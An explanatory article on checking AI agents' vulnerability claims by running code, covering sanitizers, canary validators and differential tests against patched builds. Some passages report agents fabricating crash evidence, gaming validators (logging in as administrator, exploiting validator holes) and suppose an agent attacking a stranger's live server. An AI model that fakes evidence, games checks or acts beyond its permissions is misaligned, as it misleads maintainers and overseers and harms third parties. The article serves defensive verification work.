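# Ground-truth verification of vulnerabilities reported by autonomous AI agents

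## Why does an AI agent's claim of a vulnerability need a test?

In software security, ground-truth verification means accepting a claim that a program has a security flaw only after running the program and observing the flaw. The practice predates language models, but it matters more now because AI agents report flaws faster than people can check them, and some of those flaws do not exist. These agents are language models that a surrounding program equips with tools and runs in a loop, and they search source code with little human help.

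Developers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a program that a computer can run, called a build. A bug is program behaviour that the developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, such as the rule that a stranger on the network may not run commands on the machine. A patch is a change to the source code that fixes a bug, so every fixed bug has an unpatched build from just before the change and a patched build from just after it. A finding is an agent's claim that a particular vulnerability exists, whether or not anyone has tested it.

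The C function below, invented for illustration, reads a person's name from a network message. The first byte of the message gives the length of the name, and the name follows.

```c
int read_name(const unsigned char *msg, size_t msg_len) {
    char name[16];
    if (msg_len < 1)
        return -1;
    size_t n = msg[0];
    if (n > msg_len - 1)
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, n);
    return save_name(name, n);
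}
```

The second line sets aside 16 bytes of memory for the name. The fifth line reads the length from a single byte of the message, so it can be any number up to 255. The function checks that the message contains that many bytes, but not that the name fits into 16. If a sender declares a name of 40 bytes and supplies them, the `memcpy` line copies all 40 and overwrites 24 bytes of adjacent memory. Adding `if (n > sizeof name) return -1;` before the copy fixes the flaw. Flaws this simple occur in real software. Anthropic's public dashboard of vulnerabilities found by its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026) lists one in the smart-card software OpenSC, where a copy into a 32-byte buffer has no length limit.

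A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that makes the claimed fault happen. Here it would be a 41-byte message, with one byte holding the number 40 followed by 40 letters. The unpatched build overruns its array on that message, and the patched build rejects it. The overrun may crash the program, or the program may keep running unnoticed with damaged memory, so a tester also needs an oracle, which is a mechanical check of whether the fault occurred during the run.

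### How an agent searches

Fuzzing is the older way to automate the search for vulnerabilities. It tests programs with random data to force errors, as Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) describes it. Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects, since 2016. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding what the code is for, but whatever a fuzzer reports comes with an input that has already made the program fail. *AnyPoC* (2026), a paper on generating PoCs automatically, credits this strong oracle for fuzzing's ability to use large amounts of computation with few false positives (reported findings that aren't real).

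An agent starts by reading the code. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Anthropic's model Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. One agent reads a repository and writes a guide that explains how to build the software and where outside data enters. Around fifty agents at a time then each investigate one narrow question, such as one class of attack in one component. They can write a small test program, compile it and run it in a scratch directory. If the expected fault does not appear, they examine what happened, change the hypothesis and try again. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding. Later stages merge duplicates, check whether an attacker's input can reach the fault from outside, and write the report.

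An AI agent can produce a complete vulnerability report after only reading the code, without running it to check the claim. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) gives the rule its author sets for his own agents: "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution. Anything else is noise."

### What a written argument is worth

Two reports on `read_name`, one about the unpatched code and one about the patched code, could both explain that the sender controls `n`, that the array holds 16 bytes and that `memcpy` will overrun it. The second report would be false because it leaves out one line of the patched code, and a reader couldn't tell that from the report alone. Models do fail in roughly this way. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that independent researchers testing models similar to Mythos found that AI able to detect nearly every real bug also invents plausible vulnerabilities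 in patched, correct code.

AI-written vulnerability reports can also contain invented evidence. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report to curl, the file-transfer software whose development Stenberg leads. The function named in the report did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session was made up, including the register contents (the values held in the processor) that it displayed. A maintainer would normally take such details as evidence that somebody had done the work.

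More often the model has misread the code. *AnyPoC* attributes invalid reports to missing context and misinterpreted code as well as to hallucination. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of models that filter false alarms, a model working from a prompt alone claimed that text from a web cookie could end up inside a database command. The code did contain such a path, but it would run only if 7 × 18 + 106 came to 200 or less. An agent with tools worked out that the total is 232, so the path can never run.

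An agent that uses tools to check its claim can still be wrong if it also interprets the results. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) showed an agent that had run commands to confirm its break-in. The claim was false because a quoting mistake in one command had made the agent read its own password file. *Ulysses* (2026), a paper on producing verifiable web exploits, points out that a model can get better at generating reports without getting better at verifying them.

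### The base rate

Even a judge that is only occasionally wrong about these reports may not be enough, because vulnerabilities are rare. Dolan-Gavitt's talk applied an old argument from medical testing to AI agents. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the true positives among the few sick people.

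The same calculation for code needs three numbers. The ones used here are illustrative and no measurement stands behind them. Let *p* be the share of inspected places that are vulnerable, 1 in 1,000. Let *r* be the share of vulnerable places that the judge catches, 90%. Let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless places that the judge wrongly flags, 1%. The share of alarms that are real is then

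*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8%.

In whole numbers: of 100,000 places, 100 are vulnerable and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless places, which is 999. Somebody now has 1,089 alarms to work through, and 90 are real. Lowering *f* while holding the rest fixed gives:

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
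|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 1 | 99% |

Catching more of the real vulnerabilities hardly helps. If the judge caught all of them and *f* stayed at 1%, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 8% to 9%. For even half the alarms to be real, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags harmless code must be about as low as the share of code that is vulnerable.

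Cloudflare found that a second judge with a different prompt and model caught much of the noise that an agent misses when it checks its own work. If two judges each had a 1% false-positive rate and made their mistakes independently, about 89% of the alarms that passed both would be real. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both read the same persuasive text. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review may bias a model judge, and where that happens both judges tend to wrongly accept the same report.

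Running the program avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is. The patched `read_name` will not write past its array, however well an agent argues that it does. Dolan-Gavitt's solution was therefore to make the model supply evidence and have ordinary, non-AI code check it, for instance by asking for a secret string planted where an attacker should not be able to read it. Such a test can miss many vulnerabilities and still be right about nearly all the ones it reports. If it confirmed only 45 of the 100 vulnerable places and raised one false alarm, 98% of its alarms would be real, although 55 vulnerabilities would remain in the code.

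### Have better models weakened the argument?

Dolan-Gavitt wrote in his slides that models "cannot (yet) be trusted" to validate their own findings. He added that this may change, since Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal results at the mathematics olympiad with models that checked their own work. Anthropic now offers a code-scanning product in which Claude critically reviews its own findings before the customer sees them.

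The 2026 figures are far better than 8%. According to Anthropic's dashboard, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November, and outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed, or 94.2%. With the illustrative values of *p* and *r* above, that rate requires a false-positive rate near 0.006%, or one wrong flag in about 18,000 harmless places. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a smaller sample that was also mostly genuine. Of 97 serious findings that penetration testers assessed, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid.

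These numbers need some discounting. The firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing the severe ones, so the rate among the rest is unknown. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. More importantly, it does not measure judgement by reading alone. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, so some candidates had already caused a crash before any reviewer saw them. Cloudflare also attributes the better quality of Mythos Preview's output largely to the model's ability to build a working PoC.

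The arithmetic still holds, but the 1% assumption is out of date. Agents have moved a long way down the table, and the evidence suggests that running code accounts for much of that change. These figures don't show how far a 2026 model would get by only reading code.

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers (PoCs, meaning inputs or scripts that trigger the fault). Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. About nine in ten claims described a real problem, but only one in nine was a vulnerability by the standard of the project, which had recently raised its bar for the lowest severity. Stenberg also writes that fabricated reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026.

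### Who pays for the checking

Dismissing a false finding costs far more than producing it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, or about nine cents each. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 each. Contrast Security is a vendor in this market and the half hour is an assumption, but Stenberg's own estimate for curl is higher, at hours to days per issue.

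The work of checking reports falls on the maintainers who receive them, often a handful of volunteers. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes agents, built on the open-source system OpenClaw, that search projects and submit reports on their own. Many of the people behind such submissions cannot answer a maintainer's follow-up questions. Willison's *The pressure* (2026) quotes Stenberg, curl's lead developer, as saying in May that reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. OpenSSL, whose encryption code much of the internet uses, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. curl closed its bug bounty in February 2026, and Google suspended rewards for reports on its open-source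 software from 1 October, as TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports.

Accurate reports also take maintainers' time. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 15 to 16% of reports to curl in April were confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI, but the volume of reports had doubled within a year. If the reporter doesn't supply a proof of concept (PoC), the maintainers must build one themselves to understand the fault and later test the fix. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Help Net Security that when a real exploit is attached, it is "basically job done for an engineer". GitHub now requires a working PoC with every submission, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

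Requiring proof of that kind limits which claims leave the system. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The requirement does not by itself limit what an agent does to produce a claim. An agent asked to examine `read_name` on a test machine could instead send its 41-byte message to a stranger's live server, watch the server fail, and report a finding that passes because it is true. The requirement even gives the agent a reason to write and run attack code that it would not need if it only read the source code. Whether the agent runs that code only where it is allowed to depends on its permissions and on how well its test machine is isolated, and checking the finished report changes neither.

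## Which tests can confirm a vulnerability without trusting the model?

An oracle checks whether each run of a proof of concept triggered the reported fault. It can accept a false finding when something else produces a similar result, or reject a true finding when the fault leaves no trace it can detect. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this with an agent that claims it can read any file on a web server. A lenient oracle requires one web request that returns the server's password file, but text that merely looks like a password file might pass. A strict oracle requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. False claims rarely pass the strict test, but it also rejects real flaws that expose only some of the files.

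### How AddressSanitizer detects a memory error

A C program does not check whether a write stays inside the intended array. A sanitizer is code that the compiler adds to a program to detect forbidden operations and stop the program when one occurs. The most widely used sanitizer for memory errors is AddressSanitizer (ASan), which Google engineers built. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes its two parts. During compilation, one part inserts a small test before each read or write of memory. The other is a library that replaces the functions a program uses to request and release memory.

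The tests consult shadow memory, a record of which bytes the program may touch at that moment. One shadow byte describes eight bytes of ordinary memory. A value of 0 means that all eight are usable, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means that only the first *k* are, and a negative value means that none are. To find the shadow byte for an address *A*, the inserted code divides *A* by eight, rounds down and adds a fixed offset. An access of *s* bytes (1, 2, 4 or 8) is forbidden when

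*k* ≠ 0 and (*A* mod 8) + *s* > *k*.

ASan surrounds arrays and other objects with redzones, which are stretches of memory that the program has no reason to touch. Without them, the memory just past an array could belong to another variable, and the record would show it as usable. A program may also keep an old pointer to a block of memory it has released and use it later, an error known as use-after-free. An ordinary allocator might already have given the block to another part of the program, so the access would look valid. ASan therefore marks the released block as forbidden and keeps it in quarantine, a queue that delays its reuse.

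Suppose a tester compiles the unpatched `read_name` with ASan and sends it the 41-byte message. The array `name` holds 16 bytes, which two shadow bytes with the value 0 describe. Next to them lie the negative shadow bytes of the guard zones, each at least 32 bytes wide in the original design. ASan also substitutes its own version of `memcpy`, which checks the whole destination before it copies anything. Of the 40 bytes, 16 would fit into the array and 24 would land in the guard zone, so the program stops and prints a report. Abridged and without memory addresses, it would look roughly like this:

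```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 40
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 read_name         name.c:8
    #2 handle_message    server.c:52
    #3 main              server.c:90
Memory access overflows variable 'name' (line 2)
```

The numbered lines are a stack trace, the chain of function calls in progress when the program stopped, with the innermost call first. Line 8 of `name.c` is the `memcpy` line. For a use-after-free, the report also shows where the program allocated and released the block. A 17-byte name would trigger the same kind of report, although it overruns the array by only one byte. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% from these checks.

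Triggering a vulnerability can require a very specific input. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to decode video. The flaw is in the decoder for the H.264 format, which divides each frame into slices. The decoder keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table's entries have 16 bits and can hold numbers up to 65,535, a value that the decoder also uses to mean "no slice". The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. This mismatch is harmless in ordinary video, which has a handful of slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, contains a slice 65,535. When the decoder processes a block in that slice, it mistakes an empty table entry for a neighbouring block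 in the same slice and then writes outside its buffer.

ASan can report only the write that follows the decoder's comparison of the two numbers, because the comparison itself is a permitted operation. Fuzzers can also run with ASan, but according to Carlini and colleagues, every fuzzer had missed the flaw since a 2010 rewrite made it exploitable. This is presumably because random changes to video files almost never produce a frame with that many slices. The agent instead worked out the input by reading the code. Anthropic rates the flaw below critical because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

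### How perfect is the separation?

Carlini and colleagues write that tools like ASan "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". As evidence, they report that Mozilla confirmed that all 112 Firefox bugs Anthropic sent it, found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. They also had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg after several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000.

The Firefox result is stronger than it first looks because no one at Anthropic had weeded out the bad reports from most of the 112 submitted. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's staff validated the first few findings by hand, and Mozilla then asked them to send the rest in bulk without validating each one. Mozilla did help Anthropic adjust which test cases to submit. The result also concerns bugs in general. Mozilla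 counted more than 100 fixed bugs, of which 22 were security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

A clean record over 112 reports doesn't prove that false reports never occur. If the reports were independent, a process with a 2.6% false-positive rate would still have a 5% chance of producing no false positives in 112. The way ASan works is a better argument for trusting it. Serebryany and colleagues fixed a few early false positives and claim that it now has none. In one early case, a compiler optimization read four bytes at once to fetch two fields of a three-byte record, and ASan reported the read of the fourth byte as an error. The current manual, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, advises anyone who suspects a false positive to look again, because the report is most likely correct. The exception it lists is that checks on containers,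 such as C++ vectors, can raise false alarms when only part of the program was compiled with ASan.

A report from a properly built program is very good evidence that a forbidden access took place, but the absence of a report is much weaker evidence that the code is safe. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a program that writes to position 500 of a 100-byte array. The write can land beyond the guard zone in another valid block, where ASan doesn't detect it. ASan can also miss a use-after-free if the program allocates and frees so much memory between the free and the later use that the old block leaves the quarantine. Guard zones surround whole objects, so they don't separate the fields of a single record. If `name` were one field of a large record, the 24 extra bytes could overwrite the fields after it without touching a guard zone. ASan also checks only the code that the input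 reaches. A finding that produces no crash may therefore be invented, or it may be true and need a better input or a different oracle.

### Crashes that the test harness causes

A forbidden access can occur even when the software under test has no fault. A library runs only when another program calls it, so a tester writes a test harness, a small program that passes an input to the library's functions. If the harness breaks the library's rules, even a correct library may crash. Suppose a harness allocates a 10-byte message for the patched `read_name` but passes 17 as its length, and the first byte declares a name length of 16. Both checks in the function succeed, because the function has to rely on the length it is given. `memcpy` then reads past the end of the message, and ASan correctly reports an overflow inside `read_name`, even though the mistake is in the harness.

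*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in libaom, a video encoder. A model-written harness used one input byte to choose between two image formats, but always allocated memory for the smaller one. With the larger format, the encoder read past the end of the image. ASan reported an invalid read of 475 bytes, with six library functions on the stack above the harness. To a person or model reading the trace, the error looked like a miscalculation deep inside the encoder, and an earlier system, PromeFuzz, classified it as a library bug.

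A rule based on where the crash occurs does not catch this. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for bug-finding models, counts a crash as valid unless it occurs in the harness or the run prints nothing. This rule is reasonable when the harness is known to be sound, but the libaom crash would pass it.

These errors are common when models write the harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 true bugs and 43 false crashes from its system HarnessAgent. Many of the false crashes came from calling internal functions before the library was in the required state, and others came from releasing memory that the library still owned. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) cites false-crash rates as high as 94% in earlier work. The framework requires a harness to contain no bugs of its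 own, call the library in a valid order with valid objects, use only public functions, and target functions that an attacker could plausibly reach.

The simplest remedy is to reproduce the crash without the harness. Lyu and colleagues did so for seven of the 21 bugs they found in libaom, by passing crafted files or arguments to the encoder's own command-line tools. Anthropic's scaffold (the software around the model) also lets the agent run the actual project. That probably helps explain the clean results in Firefox and FFmpeg, where a web page or a video file can serve as the input.

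### Sanitizers for other faults

MemorySanitizer detects when a program uses uninitialized memory, meaning memory it has not yet written to. It tracks which bits have been initialized and reports when a decision depends on one that hasn't. A report is good evidence that leftover data influenced the program, provided the whole program was compiled with the tool. MemorySanitizer doesn't record writes by code compiled without it, so it can report memory as uninitialized after that code has filled it.

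UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations that the C language leaves undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type. A report shows that the operation happened, but the operation may not affect security. Such mistakes are common, and integer overflows accounted for 32 of the 102 bugs that Lyu and colleagues confirmed in 20 libraries, more than any other class.

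Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, use KASAN, which applies ASan's method to kernel code. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference show the same guard zones, delayed reuse of freed memory and recorded stack traces. The result of a kernel test also depends on who ran the PoC, because only an administrator can trigger some faults, and an administrator already controls the machine. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of known flaws in Linux and two browser engines, therefore runs each kernel PoC at a declared privilege level and records which user actually ran it. An ordinary user can reach 98 of its 137 kernel flaws, and a PoC for one of those counts only if it works without administrator rights.

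Java checks array bounds itself, so a test for Java needs a signal other than out-of-bounds memory access. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, monitors sensitive functions, such as the one that starts an operating-system command, and reports a fault when a marker value controlled by the test input reaches one of them. Such a report is good evidence that outside data can reach a dangerous operation, but it can mislead if the test input enters through a function that only trusted code calls.

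### Oracles for web software

Most flaws in web applications don't cause a crash, so a tester has to arrange for something observable to happen only if the application breaks a security rule. XBOW, which builds AI agents to attack web applications, calls its checks of this kind validators, and Dolan-Gavitt's talk describes how they work.

One validator relies on a canary, a long random string planted where an attacker shouldn't be able to reach it, such as in a file outside the server's public folders, in the database, or in another user's private profile. An agent that returns the string must have found it somewhere, because it is practically impossible to guess. With canaries planted by hand, XBOW's agents found a flaw that let them bypass access controls in Redmine, a project-management system.

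A canary can still give the wrong result. Some software for home storage servers deliberately lets its users read every file on the machine, so retrieving the string there doesn't show a vulnerability. XBOW also had to change the default passwords on its test systems because agents were collecting canaries by logging in as the administrator. XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* tells customers to confirm from a privileged account that the planted value exists and is private, because a canary that anyone can read would confirm false findings and a missing one would cause true findings to be rejected. Even a well-placed canary tests only whether an attacker can read something, so it misses flaws that let an attacker alter data without reading it.

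Cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser as if it came from the site. To check for it, the validator opens a web address supplied by the agent in a real browser that runs without a display, and looks for a pop-up with an agreed message on the expected site. The pop-up is stronger evidence than the script's text appearing in the page, because it shows that the script ran. XBOW's agents found gaps in early versions of the validator. In one case, the validator had not checked what kind of address it received, and the agent supplied one that contained the script itself, so the script ran without any flaw in the site. In another, XBOW had switched off a browser protection that keeps sites apart, and the agent used this to fake the evidence. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, because it searches for whatever passes the test,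 and a hole in the validator is often easier to find than a new vulnerability.

A third type of validator tests whether an attacker can make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. The tester sets up a monitored server and checks whether the target contacts it. A request to that server shows only that something fetched the address, which could have been a security scanner following links, the agent's own machine, or a preview feature that is meant to fetch links. XBOW's stricter version attaches a web server with a canary to the target's internal network and requires the agent to retrieve the canary. This test confirmed a flaw in the database Apache Druid, but it will reject a true finding when the target makes the forbidden request and never shows the attacker the response.

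The remaining oracles check for a forbidden change of state. In cache poisoning, for example, an attacker's request causes a site's cache to store a damaged copy of a page, which the site then serves to later visitors. XBOW's validator sends an ordinary request ten times to learn which responses are stable. It then sends the agent's altered request, which should produce an error page, and repeats the ordinary one. If the error page comes back, the altered request has changed what other visitors receive. Ben Asher and colleagues used a stricter test when they asked Claude to exploit the Firefox flaws, requiring it to read and write a file on the target machine. These tests can mislead because the state may have changed for an unrelated reason, or the application may permit the change. Someone has to specify which changes are forbidden, and *Anota* (2026) uses annotations in the program to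 do this because ordinary sanitizers lack the context to recognize most violations of an application's own business rules.

Where XBOW cannot plant anything, it uses weaker evidence. To confirm that an agent can inject commands into a database, the validator requires two requests from the agent, one that makes the database pause for one second and one for five. It sends both and measures the difference in response time. A slow server could produce a similar delay by chance, and according to the talk, heuristic checks of this kind have somewhat more false positives.

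XBOW attacked a large collection of packaged web applications 100 times for each class of flaw, using automatically planted canaries and browser checks. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, and about 650 more issues had yet to be reported. Recipients don't necessarily accept XBOW's reports. Companies on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne labelled 209 of them "informative", according to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*. XBOW also says that some of its validators use a language model, so the remaining reports can't all be credited to ordinary code.

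### A second model as the judge

A model judge can weigh evidence that no fixed rule anticipates. In a single case that *VulAgent* (2025) uses to illustrate its method, a reviewing model correctly rejected five false claims about one function in the networking library libevent. Results vary enormously across larger measurements, mostly because of differences in the information the judge had.

Lyu and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether a crash is the library's fault. PromeFuzz asks a model to judge from the stack trace and summaries of the library's functions. FuzzAgent's judge can also inspect objects' contents while the program runs and look up the rules that apply to them. Lee and colleagues gave a judge the logs from three builds of each program and asked whether a crash came from the vulnerability the benchmark had set. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating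 Developer Assumptions* (2026) and *Beyond True or False* (2026) gave the judge the correct answer and asked only whether a finding matched it.

| Measurement | What the judge had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PromeFuzz, in Lyu and colleagues | Stack trace, function summaries | 1 of 316 accepted crashes was a library bug |
| FuzzAgent, in Lyu and colleagues | Object contents from the run, documentation | 102 of 128 accepted crashes were library bugs |
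| Lee and colleagues | Logs from three builds, description of the target flaw | 451 of 455 accepted cases were right; the judge missed 13 |
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* | Evidence about the known vulnerability | Agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 findings |
| *Beyond True or False* | Reference report on the known vulnerability | 1.5% of "match" and 9.0% of "mismatch" verdicts were wrong |

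PromeFuzz and FuzzAgent ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, so a better model does not explain the gap between them. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems produced different crashes, but Lyu and colleagues also examined PromeFuzz's 315 errors individually. In 239 of them, the answer depended on facts about objects that only running the code could reveal, and in 55 the judge had received the wrong documentation. In only 21 cases, the judge had enough evidence and misread it. Using a different model as the judge, as Cloudflare recommends, would have helped little because that model would have lacked the same facts.

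Mechanical checks made many errors in the results from Lee and colleagues. A rule that accepts any crash credited GPT-5.5 with 116 solved Linux tasks, but only 106 of them were correct. A stricter rule, which also requires a clean run on the patched build, rejected 204 of the 464 correct solutions across all the agents tested, while the model judge rejected only 13. However, the judge was reading sanitizer reports, and it made no errors on the browser engines, where those reports identify the exact file and line. The sanitizer had already established that a fault occurred, so the judge only had to decide whether it was the fault that the task asked for.

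The judge in that benchmark also reads the PoC's source code, which the agent under test wrote, so persuasive text in a comment, for example, could in principle still reach the judge. Anthropic's procedure uses both kinds of check. ASan provides the evidence that a memory error occurred, and a final run of the model then reads the bug report and filters out faults that are technically valid but too obscure to matter.

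## What is proved when a fault appears only in the unpatched build?

A sanitizer report shows that a program did something forbidden, but the bug responsible may not be the vulnerability the agent described. If the developers have already fixed that vulnerability, a tester can check the connection with a differential test, which runs the same PoC on the unpatched and patched builds.

Let *U* be the unpatched build, *P* the patched build and *x* the PoC. Write *O*(*B*, *x*) = 1 if the oracle reports a fault when build *B* runs on *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The test accepts *x* when

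*O*(*U*, *x*) = 1 and *O*(*P*, *x*) = 0.

The patched build serves as the experimental control. Both runs use the same input, oracle and machine, and a careful tester compiles both builds the same way. The patch is then the only difference between them, so it must be why the fault disappears.

An accepted PoC therefore shows that the fault occurs in the unpatched build and depends on code the patch changed. A tester usually also wants to conclude that the PoC triggers the vulnerability the agent reported. That follows only if the patch fixes that vulnerability and changes nothing else that affects the PoC. The two runs can't show whether the patch meets these conditions, and most of the errors described below arise because it doesn't.

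### The four outcomes

Suppose an agent claims that a long name overflows the array in `read_name`, and that the patch is the one-line length check. Each combination of results can occur with a different message. Two rows need an extra assumption about the code, explained below the table.

| Unpatched build | Patched build | Message | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | No fault | Declares a 40-byte name and supplies it | The fault depends on code that the patch changed |
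| Fault | Fault | Declares an empty name | The patch does not remove this fault |
| No fault | Fault | Declares a 16-byte name and supplies it | The patch introduced a fault |
| No fault | No fault | Declares a 40-byte name but supplies 10 bytes | Nothing about whether the claim is true |

The second row applies if `save_name` reads the last character of the name. When the name is empty, `save_name` reads the byte just before the array, and ASan reports that read in both builds. This is a real bug, but not the one the agent claimed.

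A fault in both builds can also mean that the patch is incomplete. If the developer had written `n > 32` instead of `n > sizeof name`, a 20-byte name would still overrun the array in the patched build. The 40-byte name would still pass the differential test, because the faulty patch rejects it. A differential test can therefore reveal an incomplete patch only if someone supplies an input that still triggers the fault in the patched build.

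The test harness may also be at fault. The earlier harness that overstated the length of its message would crash both builds. A tester can compare the two sanitizer reports to tell these cases apart. An overflow of the same array at the same line suggests an incomplete patch, while a fault in `save_name` suggests a different bug. If the fault disappears when the tester sends the same message to the real program, the harness probably caused it.

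The third row assumes that the developer's patch also added `name[n] = '\0'` to mark the end of the name. A 16-byte name passes the new length check and fills the array exactly, so the added zero is written one byte past the end. The differential test correctly rejects this PoC, since it doesn't demonstrate the reported flaw. A tester who looks only at accepted PoCs would miss the new overflow that the patch created.

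If neither build faults, the agent may still be right. In the last row, the agent correctly understood the overflow but supplied too few bytes, so an earlier check in the function rejects the message. The oracle may also be unable to detect the fault. For example, ASan can't detect an overrun that stays inside a single record.

### How testers find the fix

A large collection of differential tests needs thousands of pairs of builds, and identifying each fix by hand would be tedious. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, makes it possible to do this automatically. When OSS-Fuzz finds a fault, it stores the input that triggered it and reports the fault to the developers. It then rebuilds the project every day and runs the stored input again. On the first day the input no longer triggers the fault, OSS-Fuzz marks the fault as fixed.

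The fix must then be among the commits (recorded changes to the source code) that the developers made since the previous day's build. A binary search finds it by building the version in the middle of the list and running the stored input. If the fault still occurs, the fix came later; otherwise it came at that commit or earlier. Each test halves the list, so 16 candidate commits take four tests. The version just before the chosen commit becomes the unpatched build, and the version with the commit becomes the patched one. The ARVO dataset packages OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities in containers, self-contained software environments that let other researchers rebuild both versions years later.

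This procedure is circular. It defines the fix as the first commit at which the known PoC stops working, so the known PoC is certain to pass a differential test on the resulting pair of builds. Passing shows that the containers reproduce the original result, but not that the search found the right commit.

An unrelated change may also stop a PoC from working. Suppose the developers of the program that contains `read_name` commit a change requiring every message to start with the version number 1. The stored 41-byte PoC starts with the number 40, so the new program rejects it before calling `read_name`. The overflow is still there, but the search returns this commit as the fix. Every PoC in the old format that crashes the unpatched build will then pass the differential test, including the one that declares an empty name and has nothing to do with the overflow.

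Evidence from outside the test can catch such mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked the model GPT-4.1 to read each commit message and discard any that did not describe a vulnerability or its location, or that described several fixes. One example of a message to reject is "Code modernization", which could well belong to a commit that removed a fault by accident. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities from an overlapping team, used the same search and lost about half its candidates at this stage. That half probably includes some genuine fixes, because the filter also rejects messages that are too vague to use, such as "Fix illegal memory access".

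Two of the CyberGym researchers checked 300 of the filter's decisions by hand. Six of the 150 vulnerabilities it had kept lacked the information needed to locate the flaw, so its precision was 96%. That figure measures how useful the descriptions are. It is only indirect evidence of how often the search chose the wrong commit, because a commit message can clearly describe one real fix while another change in the same commit stops the PoC.

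### CyberGym

Wang and colleagues used these pairs to build CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. They took 1,368 from ARVO and collected 139 newer ones themselves. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines in one file. Nearly all the vulnerabilities are memory errors in C and C++ programs, because the benchmark relies on sanitizers. The most common type is a read past the end of a heap block (memory that a program requests while it runs), with 458 cases, followed by use of uninitialized memory, with 287.

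An agent succeeds at a task if its PoC causes a sanitizer crash in the unpatched build but not in the patched build. The benchmark has four levels, each adding information to the one before. The last column gives GPT-4.1's success rates in the open-source agent scaffold OpenHands.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the unpatched version | 3.5% |
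| 1 | Also a text description of the vulnerability | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the stack trace that the known PoC produces | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code | 17.1% |

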